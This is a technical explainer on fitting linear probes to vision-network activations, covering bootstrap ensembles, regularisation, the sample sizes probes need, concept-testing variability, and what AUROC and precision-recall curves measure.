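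They then estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the data. On the training examples, the fitted weights now scored 12% to 59% better than equal weights on the gap between the classes relative to their spread. On held-out examples, they were worse than equal weights in all 18 cases, by 0.2 to 9.2 AUROC points, even though equal weights were a possible solution of the fit.

Regularisation can help a single fit catch up. In the same experiment, Guo and colleagues regularised the estimate behind the fitted weights, choosing the strength that worked best, and the result stayed within 0.58 points of the plain average even with a sixteenth of the data.

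### How much variance averaging removes

Imagine that researchers could collect many datasets of n images, build an ensemble from each, and record the logits for one fixed new image. Let σ² be the variance of a single member's logit across all this repetition, and ρ the correlation between two members of the same ensemble. The variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

The second term shrinks as B grows, but the first does not, because all the members come from the same n images and share whatever is peculiar about them. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.6:

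| Number of members | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 0.604 |

Ten members achieve most of the possible reduction, and going from 30 to 100 makes almost no difference.

In the table, the ensemble is 40% less variable than one of its own members. Its advantage over an ordinary probe is smaller, if there is one, because a member is noisier than a probe fitted to all the data. In this example, the ensemble is less variable than a full-data probe only if that probe's variance is above about 0.6.

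The mean-difference probe shows how the whole gain can disappear. Suppose its score for a new image has variance 1 when it uses all the images. Resampling within each class adds about the same amount of variance again, so a member has variance 2. Two members have only the original dataset in common, which gives them a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The formula then gives

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2/B = 1 + 1/B

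With 100 members the variance is 1.01, slightly worse than that of the single probe. Here averaging merely removes the noise that resampling introduced.

The formula covers only variance. If the members all respond to the water behind a bird, so does their average.

### Which probes benefit

Breiman argued that bagging helps unstable procedures, whose results can change a lot when the data change a little. Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu analysed this mathematically in 2002. A simple case of their analysis is a yes-or-no decision, such as a program that reports 1 if the average of n measurements is positive and 0 otherwise. If the true average is zero, the report is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so its variance is 1/4.

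Consider a predictor that outputs 1 if the average of n measurements is positive and 0 otherwise. Bagging replaces this output with the share of resamples whose average is positive. For large n, this share is close to Φ(√n·x̄/τ), where x̄ is the observed average, τ is the standard deviation of one measurement and Φ is the normal distribution function. When the true average is zero, √n·x̄/τ follows a standard normal distribution, so the share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its variance is then 1/12, a third of the original predictor's 1/4. When the true average is far from zero, nearly all resamples have averages of the same sign, and bagging changes little.

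Linear probes can fall anywhere between these extremes. With separable data and almost no penalty, one mislabelled image near the boundary can rotate the probe's direction. In a bootstrap ensemble, 37% of the members never train on that image, which reduces its influence on the average but doesn't remove it. With a strong penalty, the probe's direction is close to the difference between the class means, which averaging doesn't improve.

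In a high-dimensional layer, most training images can be support vectors, as they were in the *FastCAV* experiments. Even a weakly regularised probe may therefore be fairly stable, and an ensemble would then improve it less than if the boundary depended on only two or three images, as in textbook examples.

Resampling can also create instability that the full dataset did not have. A linear probe can separate almost any set of random labels if there are fewer than about two images for each number in the activation. With 6,000 randomly labelled images and 2,048 numbers per activation, the full dataset is very unlikely to be separable. A resample contains only about 3,800 distinct images, so it almost certainly is separable, and unpenalised logistic regression then has no finite solution. Every member of the ensemble therefore needs a penalty, even if the single probe does not.

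### A tuned penalty as the rival

Averaging can act as regularisation. The clearest results concern least squares. *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles* (2019) studies the average of many unpenalised fits, each using a random subset of the examples and a random subset of the features (the numbers that describe each example). For Gaussian data in the limit of large datasets, the best such ensemble has exactly the same error as the best ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty.

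Part of the reason is that a small subset of the data contains only some of the directions in which activations vary. If a subset has fewer images than the activation has dimensions, the shortest least-squares solution lies entirely within the directions those images span. Almost every subset captures the high-variance directions, but only some capture the low-variance directions well, so averaging shrinks the weights along the low-variance directions most. Ridge regression also shrinks these weights most, because it multiplies the weight along each principal direction by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance in that direction.

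*Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) extends this work and mentions similar connections between ridge penalties and noisy training, data augmentation and early stopping. Neither result applies exactly to a bootstrap ensemble of probes, which uses logistic loss, samples with replacement and trains every probe on the full activation. But they make it plausible that a better choice of λ would give a single probe much of the benefit of an ensemble.

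A fair comparison would therefore tune λ separately for the single probe and for the ensemble, using cross-validation on the same images. The best λ may well be smaller for the ensemble's members, since averaging already regularises. If the ensemble does better at a program's default λ, the default may have been too weak for the single probe. Tuning also takes little compute, since trying ten values of λ with five-fold cross-validation requires 50 fits, half as many as one ensemble of 100 probes.

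Without such a comparison on a vision network, the closest recent work is HalluTracer, which studies language models. For each of three resamples, Guo and colleagues fitted a penalised logistic probe to every attention head, a component that moves information between words, and kept the best head in each layer. The full method had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons with other detectors. The paper's main experiments vary the layers, the heads and the rule for combining scores, but always use three resamples, so they do not measure how much the bootstrap contributed.

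One of their side experiments suggests that averaging similar probes has limited value. The probabilities from different heads in the same layer had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.75, and averaging the five best heads instead of using only the best one changed AUROC by at most 0.1 points. Members of a bootstrap ensemble read the same activation and share most of their training images, so they may be even more alike. On this evidence, a bootstrap ensemble is unlikely to beat a well-tuned single probe by much.

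### Disagreement among members as a measure of uncertainty

The second use of an ensemble treats each resample as a stand-in for a new dataset. If the members disagree about an image, the researcher concludes that a probe fitted to different images might have scored it differently. Researchers can measure disagreement by the spread of the members' logits for one image, or by the angles between the members' directions.

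Within one ensemble the dataset is fixed, so the variance among the probes is only (1 − ρ)σ², the part that resampling creates. For the mean-difference probe this is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the variance of the single probe across new datasets. When these two variances match, the bootstrap measures uncertainty correctly. For many fitting methods they match approximately if there are far more examples than dimensions.

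Estimating the spread across members takes more members than averaging them does. The estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 50% with three members and about 7% with 100, not counting any error in the bootstrap itself.

That error becomes serious when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. El Karoui and Purdom studied linear regression with fewer dimensions than examples, but not many fewer. They required only a correct confidence interval for one weight chosen in advance, which they considered a minimal requirement. Their simulated data had no outliers or dependence.

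Resampling whole examples, as a bootstrap ensemble does, produced intervals so wide that they were nearly useless. One explanation is that a resample has fewer distinct examples than the original dataset. If there are half as many dimensions as examples, the ratio of dimensions to distinct examples in a resample is about 0.79, and least squares becomes much more variable as that ratio approaches 1.

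El Karoui and Purdom also tested the residual bootstrap, which keeps the inputs fixed and resamples the regression errors. It failed in the opposite direction. Its intervals were meant to miss the true value 5% of the time, but they missed it 10% to 15% of the time with 0.3 dimensions per example and about 20% of the time with 0.5.

Clarté and colleagues extended the analysis to penalised logistic regression and to cases with more dimensions than examples, which are common in probing. They derived formulas for how the true variance and the bootstrap estimate change with the ratio of examples to dimensions. With a weak penalty and more examples than dimensions, their results match those of El Karoui and Purdom. With more dimensions than examples, the bootstrap underestimates the variance, so the members agree more than probes fitted to new datasets would. A well-chosen penalty reduces this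 underestimate but does not eliminate it.

With enough data, the bootstrap estimates variance very well. For ridge regression, its error relative to the true variance falls with the square of the ratio of examples to dimensions. It estimates bias less well, understating it even when there are many examples per dimension.

A researcher with 400 labelled images and a pooled ResNet-50 activation of 2,048 numbers has about 0.2 images per dimension. Reaching ten per dimension would take more than 20,000 images. This count may be too pessimistic, because the theory assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions, and activations in real networks don't. Clarté and colleagues leave open whether this unequal variation helps or hurts.

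A simple way to check whether the spread within an ensemble measures uncertainty is to split the labelled images in half, build an ensemble from each half and compare their directions. The two ensembles share no images, so the difference between them includes the error that the members of a single ensemble have in common. If the directions differ much more than expected from the spread within each ensemble, the spread is too small to measure uncertainty. The check applies to probes trained on half the images, which vary more than probes trained on all of them.

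### Repeated runs in concept testing

Vision researchers have long repeated their probes for a similar reason. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. This sensitivity test counts the images whose class score would rise along a probe direction. They warned that even a random set of images yields a direction, so one result could be meaningless. They therefore trained the probe many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random negatives. They then used a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differed from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests.

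Unlike a bootstrap ensemble, this procedure redraws only the negatives, and it averages the TCAV scores instead of the probes' outputs. All 500 probes share the same positives (as few as 30 in some experiments), so the test cannot detect whether those images are unusual. Passing the test also doesn't imply a large effect. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the standard error of their mean over 500 runs is 0.0045, and a mean of 0.52 passes easily.

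Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions and with the positives kept fixed, the variance of the probe's weights falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives. They confirmed this on ResNet-50, a vision transformer and two other image classifiers, fitting 50 probes at each of several values of N between 10 and 300. The rule held for logistic regression, SVMs and mean differences.

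Splitting the negatives between several probes and averaging their weights therefore doesn't make the direction more stable than fitting one probe to all the negatives. If the variance is c/N for some constant c, and R negatives are divided into s equal batches, each probe has variance cs/R. Averaging the s probes gives c/R, the same as a single probe fitted to all R. For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend one mean-difference probe with as many negatives as possible. However, extra negatives don't reduce the uncertainty from the positives, and the image collection they used has only about 50 positives per concept on average.

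In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N increased, even though the direction kept getting more stable. The score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, and when the sensitivity is close to zero, a tiny change in direction can flip that sign, however precise the probe is. The variance of a score averaged over s independent runs does fall, in proportion to 1/s, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest number of negatives each to get stable scores.

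Schnoor and colleagues dispute this use of the data because, with a fixed number of images, more runs mean fewer images per run and noisier individual scores. They propose fitting one probe to all the images and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity and α controls how sharply the function rises. An image with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about a half. If the probe's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, a suitable α gives a score with the same mean as the repeated runs and no more variance.

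Bühlmann and Yu's analysis gives this function for a bagged decision. Repeated runs help TCAV mainly by smoothing a hard threshold, and a formula can smooth it without repeated runs. A probe's logit has no threshold to smooth, so the reduction TCAV gets from repetition is not evidence that an ensemble of probes would rank images better.

### An ensemble that names neurons

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng applied the bootstrap to methods that assign a name such as "striped" to a single neuron in a vision network. These methods compare the neuron's responses to many images with a list of concepts. They resampled the images 100 times and ran the naming method on each resample. Because names cannot be averaged, they recorded how often the method chose each one.

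They tested NetDissect, which compares the neuron's responses with regions that people have labelled, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses the image-and-text network CLIP. The table gives the average share of resamples that agreed on the most common name and, in brackets, the average number of names needed to cover 90% of the resamples.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% (3.1) | 79.2% (2.1) |
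| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 51.2% (5.9) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% (5.6) | 27.8% (7.0) |

NetDissect was the more stable method on two networks but by far the less stable on the third, ConvNeXt-Base. There, the most common name won in only about a quarter of the resamples, so a researcher would have had little reason to trust the name from a single run. Researchers can't detect this instability from one run, which is a good argument for resampling even where averaging doesn't improve accuracy.

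A name can be wrong even when most resamples agree on it. Yan and colleagues guarantee, with a certain probability, that a set of frequent names will contain the right one if that name is on the list and fits the neuron better than every other name by a fixed margin. Their proof treats the 100 resamples as independent trials, but all of them come from one collection of images. If stripes appear only on zebras in that collection, a neuron for zebras and a neuron for stripes will look much the same in every resample.

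## How many labelled images each probe needs

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, and people who fit probes often have fewer labelled images than weights. The probe can still be good, but they can't judge that from how well it fits the training images. On vision networks, a few dozen images have been enough for some features, while for others logistic regression and SVM probes were still improving at 500 images per class.

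### Why a perfect fit to the training images shows so little

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can reproduce. Take p points in N dimensions and boundaries that pass through the origin. The points must be in general position, meaning that every set of N or fewer is linearly independent. Of the 2ᵖ possible labellings, the number that some boundary separates is

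C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Start with a labelling of p points that some boundary separates, and add a new point. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings produce two. Hence

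C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

Repeating this step back to a single point, which has two labellings, gives the formula.

A probe's constant b means its boundary need not pass through the origin. This has the same effect as adding one dimension, so N is d + 1 for an activation of d numbers. The tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the corners of a square are four points with d = 2, and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions are "striped against plain" and its reverse.

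With up to d + 1 images, a linear probe can separate every labelling, and with 2(d + 1) images it can separate exactly half. The change is abrupt when d is large. For an activation of 768 numbers:

| Labelled images | Share of labellings a linear probe can separate |
|---|---|
| Up to 769 | 100% |
| 1,450 | 99% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,630 | 1% |

Someone who fits a weakly regularised probe to 100 images should therefore expect perfect training accuracy, whatever the labels.

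A probe does not necessarily need more images than dimensions. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* is by a teacher who warned students for 25 years against using too few examples for the number of dimensions, with a rule of thumb of at least two examples per dimension. He stopped because SVMs and neural networks kept working well with fewer. Cover's count treats all labellings as equally likely, but people choose labels that mean something, and similar objects tend to have similar activations and the same label.

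### How dimension and noise affect the number

A simple model shows how images and dimensions trade off for the mean-difference probe. Suppose that within each class every number in the activation varies independently with variance 1, and that the class means are a distance δ apart. With n images per class, each entry of the estimated mean difference has an error with variance 2/n. Over d entries, the squared length of the error is about 2d/n, so the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about

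δ / √(δ² + 2d/n)

The AUROC on new images is then about Φ(δ × cosine / √2). With δ = 2:

| Images per class | AUROC with 768 numbers | AUROC with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Only the ratio d/n matters here, so halving the number of dimensions helps as much as doubling the number of images, provided the gap between the classes stays the same. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the table is unsuitable for planning a dataset.

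Average pooling is the easiest way to reduce d, but how much it shrinks the gap depends on the feature. If grass raises a channel's value at all 49 positions of ResNet-50's last grid, and the noise at those positions is independent, pooling leaves the gap unchanged and divides the standard deviation of the noise by seven. If a beak raises the value at only one position, pooling divides the gap by 49 and the noise by seven, so the ratio of gap to noise falls by a factor of seven. Noise at neighbouring positions is usually correlated, so the real gain for grass is smaller and the real loss for the beak is larger.

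Another option is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which activations vary most, and keep only those. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) includes this method among its probes for language models, with the number of directions chosen by validation. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can find the directions from unlabelled images. The method fails if the feature lies along a direction with little variance.

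Regularisation shrinks low-variance directions instead of removing them. For ridge regression, the sum of the shrinkage factors is an effective number of dimensions,

∑ v/(v + λ)

where v is the variance along each principal direction. Suppose an activation has 20 directions with variance 1 and 748 with variance 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the effective number is about 86 instead of 768, and with λ = 1 it is about 17. The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect. A boundary that separates random labels still exists, but it usually requires a long weight vector, which the penalty makes expensive.

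### Learning curves on three vision transformers

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison on images, tested 16 ways of finding a feature's direction in three pretrained vision transformers: DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP 2. Each method used the final vector of 768 numbers that the network produces for an image. The methods included logistic regression, SVMs, mean differences and several based on sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

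The images came from six collections. CelebA has photographs of faces labelled for attributes such as "smiling" and "bald", and the benchmark uses 39 of these attributes as features. ISIC has photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a ruler, hair, a gel bubble or dark corners. Waterbirds and CounterAnimal vary the background behind an animal. ImageNet-W adds a written watermark to ordinary photographs, and ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur.

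Zaigrajew and colleagues trained each probe on 500 positive and 500 negative images when the collection had that many. For logistic regression and SVMs, they used cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength from 20 values. Cover's formula implies that a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 of these images' feature vectors, so the scores below come from images outside the training set.

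| Network and images | Logistic regression | SVM | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, faces | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| CLIP, faces | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| SigLIP 2, faces | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DINOv2, skin lesions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| CLIP, skin lesions | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SigLIP 2, skin lesions | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

These are AUROCs averaged over the features. Two nonlinear probes, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a pretrained classifier called TabPFN, did no better than logistic regression on the faces, to two decimal places. Zaigrajew and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the linear and nonlinear probes, but three of their 12 comparisons on faces have p-values below 0.05, though the gaps must be small. On the skin lesions, the test could not have found a significant difference, because it compares methods feature by feature and its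 smallest possible p-value with four features is 0.125.

The learning curves cover 10 to 500 training images per class. On the faces, mean differences levelled off at around 300, while logistic regression and SVMs were still improving at 500. On the watermarked photographs, nearly every method had an AUROC close to 1. Mean differences settled there after 50 to 100 images per class, but the directions found by logistic regression and SVMs kept changing up to 500. Probes needed the fewest images when the negatives included a copy of each watermarked photograph without the watermark, because each pair then differed only in the watermark.

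The mean difference levels off early because it has to estimate only 768 averages per class, one for each feature. Logistic regression and SVMs can also use the nearly 300,000 correlations between features, and they do this better with more images. Levelling off early is therefore not an advantage in itself, and on these images the mean difference levels off at a lower performance than the other two methods.

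The other probes can overtake the mean difference with fairly few images. Zaigrajew and colleagues looked for a "water background" direction by comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, so that the kind of bird would not be confused with the background. The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, but logistic regression still reached 0.94 on DINOv2, against 0.84 for the mean difference. Its lead was smaller on CLIP (0.98 against 0.94) and very small on SigLIP 2 (0.98 against 0.97).

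The penalty λ is hard to choose with very few images. The benchmark uses five-fold cross-validation for training sets of fewer than 128 images. With ten images per class, each fold contains two positives and two negatives, which make only four pairs. The AUROC of a fold therefore moves in steps of 0.25, which is too coarse to distinguish most values of λ.

Comparing more kinds of probe doesn't solve this. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation scores to choose the best of several methods on each of 113 language tasks, with up to 1,024 training examples. When they added sparse-autoencoder probes to the candidates, the average test score fell slightly.

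### Differences that AUROC does not show

Logistic regression and SVMs have the same AUROC on the faces, but they find different directions. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured this in three ways. Overlap is the highest cosine similarity between a feature's direction and that of any other feature. Robustness is the fraction of a probe's AUROC that remains after deleting another feature's direction from the activations, in the worst case. Collateral damage is the accuracy that a separate classifier loses when someone deletes a feature's direction from images that don't have the feature. On the faces, that classifier predicts whether the person is male. For DINOv2:

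| | Logistic regression | SVM | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Overlap | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Collateral damage (percentage points) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 15.3 |

The mean difference does badly because the features in CelebA are strongly related. For moustaches, goatees and sideburns, more than 99% of the faces with each feature are male. The mean differences for all three therefore contain the average difference between male and female faces, and deleting any of them removes information that the classifier needs. Logistic regression and SVMs can cancel some of what the features share, and their overlap kept falling as the number of images grew. For these probes, extra images can improve the direction as well as the ranking.

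The SVM's advantage over logistic regression is less certain. The SVM caused less damage on the faces in all three networks, but the figure for logistic regression varies so much between features that its error range (0.35 ± 0.46) includes zero.

Useless directions can also have low overlap and cause little damage when deleted. The overlap among 39 random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.08, which is lower than the SVM's, and deleting one would do almost no damage because it would remove almost nothing. The damage figure needs to be paired with a measure of whether the deletion removed the feature. The face photographs can't provide that measure because they have no matching versions without the feature.

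Each watermarked photograph has a copy that is identical except for the watermark. In SigLIP 2, writing "husky" across pictures of cats lowered the classifier's accuracy by 16 points. Deleting the mean difference recovered 89% of the loss, while deleting the SVM direction recovered 61% and the logistic-regression direction 51%. For pictures of goldfish with the word "church", they recovered 81%, 31% and 34% respectively. This agrees with Pahde and colleagues' experiments on timestamps. The mean difference is the better direction for removing a feature when the positives and negatives otherwise match, but a poor one when they also differ in other ways. With blur or noise in place of the watermark, none of the three recovered more than a tenth of the loss.

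AUROC doesn't predict any of this well. One of the 16 methods, AurA, weights each number in the activation by how well that number alone ranks positives above negatives. On the faces with DINOv2, AurA and the mean difference both had an AUROC of 0.83, but AurA caused 0.6 points of collateral damage and the mean difference caused 15.3. On CounterAnimal with CLIP, logistic regression and SVMs separated the backgrounds perfectly, while AurA had an AUROC of 0.97. Yet deleting AurA's directions improved a newly trained animal classifier by 2.4 points, compared with 1.6 for logistic regression and 1.9 for the SVM.

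### Sex and age in photographs of gorillas

In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller training set. They used 45,232 photographs of wild gorillas and a DINOv3 vision transformer trained on some of them to recognise individuals, without labels for sex or age. At each layer they averaged all the tokens into a vector of 768 numbers and fitted the three kinds of probe. They trained the sex probes on 46 gorillas, 31 of them female, and tested them on 21 others that were in neither the probes' training data nor the network's gorilla training data.

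At the best layer, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age (adult or not). The SVM's scores and directions were nearly identical to those of logistic regression in the later layers. The mean difference reached at most 0.77 for sex, trailing logistic regression by much more than it did on CelebA.

The AUROC on the training gorillas was 1.00, but a probe could probably have achieved this even if someone had assigned each gorilla's sex at random. Photographs of the same gorilla have similar activations in this network, so the training set may behave more like 46 tight clusters than like thousands of separate points. A perfect score on separate points would be more impressive, because Cover's result implies that no linear probe could separate many thousands of randomly labelled points in 768 dimensions.

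Nolting and colleagues then trained sex probes on one randomly chosen photograph of each of 46 gorillas, and repeated the draw 32 times. The probes still separated unseen males from unseen females well in the middle and late layers. The number of animals therefore seems to matter more than the number of photographs.

Nolting and colleagues' results on other species also suggest that the number of photographs can be misleading. With 1,861 photographs of 30 jaguars, the sex probe reached 0.86. A polar bear collection has 138,363 images but only 13 bears, and two of its zoos have only females, so a probe could identify sex by recognising the enclosure. Holding out a whole zoo to prevent this gave an AUROC of 1.0, but the held-out set contained only two bears.

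The gorilla probe was stable when trained on all the photographs. Removing any one gorilla from the training set changed the AUROC on unseen animals by at most 0.016, and varying the strength of regularisation changed it by 0.008 on average in the second half of the network. Blackbacks, males that have not fully matured and can look like adult females, had the most influence on the probe's direction. They were about four times as common among the most influential training images as in the whole training set. For a boundary like this one, adding photographs of ambiguous animals would probably help more than adding photographs of obvious silverbacks.

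A version of DINOv3 with no gorilla training gave similar AUROCs, so sex was already easy to predict from the general-purpose network's features. The probe directions in the two versions were very different by the final layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25.

Nolting and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the sex direction to recognise individuals. They took a photograph, added a multiple of the direction to every token at one layer, and ran the remaining layers. They found the five most similar photographs of other gorillas and took the gorilla that appeared most often as the match. In 24% of cases, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Adding random directions of the same length did this in less than 4% of cases.

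Large changes can also push an activation so far from normal that the match is meaningless. To check for this, they counted how often the altered photograph ended up farther from its nearest neighbour than 99% of ordinary photographs are from theirs. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases at the strength that gave the 24%, but in nearly all cases at four times that strength.

This is good evidence that sex affects which gorillas the network matches. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the layer that best balanced changing matches against damaging the activations. They also steered with the logistic-regression direction because it had the higher AUROC, but the stripes example showed that a higher AUROC does not make a direction better for steering.

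Steering by age worked less well, even though the age probe's AUROC was almost as high. It had a substantial effect only at strengths that already pushed many activations out of the normal range. Nolting and colleagues attribute this to gorillas of the same age group forming tighter clusters, which makes it harder to move an activation out of its cluster without making it abnormal.

### When positives are rare

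Often only positive examples are scarce. An archive may have five photographs of a rare animal and thousands without it. The closest experiment, in Tyagi and Heimersheim's *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025), was on language models. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers, using 1 to 150 positive examples, and compared balanced training sets with sets that included every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

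With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probe designs by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

The simple model above gives a similar pattern. The error in each entry of the mean difference has variance 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ for n₊ positives and n₋ negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4. Unlimited negatives would reduce it to 0.2, the same as ten of each. For an activation of 50 numbers, that raises the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78. Starting from 100 of each, unlimited negatives also halve the variance, but the AUROC rises only from 0.90 to 0.91 because the direction was already accurate.

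Extra negatives can't make up for positives that are all alike. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their spam probes on text messages instead of emails, extra negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150. Doubling the positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 this way made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated emails.

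This may not hold for images. Spam is an easy concept for a large language model, and the main experiments used only one layer per model. They also used a fixed penalty, because setting aside positives to tune it would have left too few for training. Anyone with five positives has the same problem, and a fairly strong penalty chosen in advance is probably safer than one tuned on two or three examples.

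### Where a bootstrap ensemble should help

None of these experiments included a bootstrap ensemble, so we can only infer how one would perform with a given number of images. Averaging should help most when a single probe changes a lot from one sample of images to the next, which happens with few images, many dimensions and a weak penalty. On CelebA, that probably means 10 to 100 images per class.

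Resampling also does the most harm when positives are scarce. If five positives are resampled separately from the negatives, a resample contains 3.4 different positives on average, and only 4% of resamples contain all five. With one photograph of each of 46 gorillas, each ensemble member trains on about 29 of the animals. A stronger penalty or extra negatives might help just as much without leaving out positives.

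An ensemble is unlikely to raise the AUROC of a probe like the full gorilla probe, which hardly changed when an animal was missing or the penalty was different. It also shouldn't help the mean difference, as the earlier variance calculation showed. The effect is less certain for logistic regression on CelebA with 500 images per class, where the direction was still changing. Averaging might stabilize the direction and reduce its overlap with other features, even if the AUROC stayed the same.

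The 32 gorilla draws could be reused, with little extra computation, to test whether averaging probes helps. Each draw produced a probe trained on one photograph per animal, and averaging the probes' weight vectors would give an ensemble much like a bootstrap ensemble. A researcher could compare it with a single well-regularised probe trained on all the photographs from the 32 draws, about 1,500 at most. Both would be trained on the same 46 animals, so any difference in performance on other gorillas would come from the averaging.

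## What AUROC measures and how it can flatter a probe

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the test images. It is the share of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. For example, a probe for stripes might give three striped images scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four plain images scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The striped image at 0.9 outranks all four plain ones, and the other two each outrank three. That makes 10 correct pairs out of 12, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

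AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As a threshold moves down through the scores, the curve plots the share of positives above it (recall) against the share of negatives above it (the false positive rate). Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained why this area equals the share of correctly ranked positive-negative pairs, whatever the distribution of the scores.

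### Thresholds, calibration and rare features

Halving all seven scores would not change the AUROC, but a threshold of 0.5 would then miss every striped image. You therefore can't tell from AUROC whether a threshold is sensible, or whether the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the images it scores at 0.9 really have stripes. Because AUROC doesn't require calibrated scores, it is convenient for comparing kinds of probe, including SVM and mean-difference probes, whose scores are not probabilities. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that a high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good direction for altering activations.

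AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the feature is, though that can decide whether a probe is useful. For example, suppose that at some threshold a probe finds 80% of striped images and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones. If the scores in both classes are Gaussian with the same spread, its AUROC is 0.96. The table gives its results at that threshold on 10,000 images. Precision is the share of flagged images that have stripes.

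| Share of images with stripes | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which here gives a precision of 94%. In an archive where one image in a hundred has stripes, six out of seven flagged images would be wrong. If R is the recall, F the false positive rate and π the share of images with the feature, then precision is

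πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A researcher can therefore measure R and F on a balanced test set and work out the precision for any other collection, if the images within each class are similar in both.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. Average precision, a common estimate of the area under this curve, is the mean of the precision at each positive. In the seven-image example, those precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. If each of the four plain images were replaced by ten with the same score, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the average precision would drop to 0.47.

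Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, consider this sensitivity an advantage. In their example, a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 on 10 positives and 10 negatives, but only 0.33 on 5 positives and 15 negatives. They think a ROC curve makes it easy to miss how poor the second result is. Such warnings are still common, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, says that AUROC can be deceptive when positives are very rare.

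Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) disagree in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated classifiers on 10,000 examples with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. AUROC stayed the same, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically, and subtracting the chance level or dividing by it did not correct for this. Precision-recall areas are therefore not comparable between datasets with different proportions of positives. When the highest-scoring images matter most, they suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 10%.

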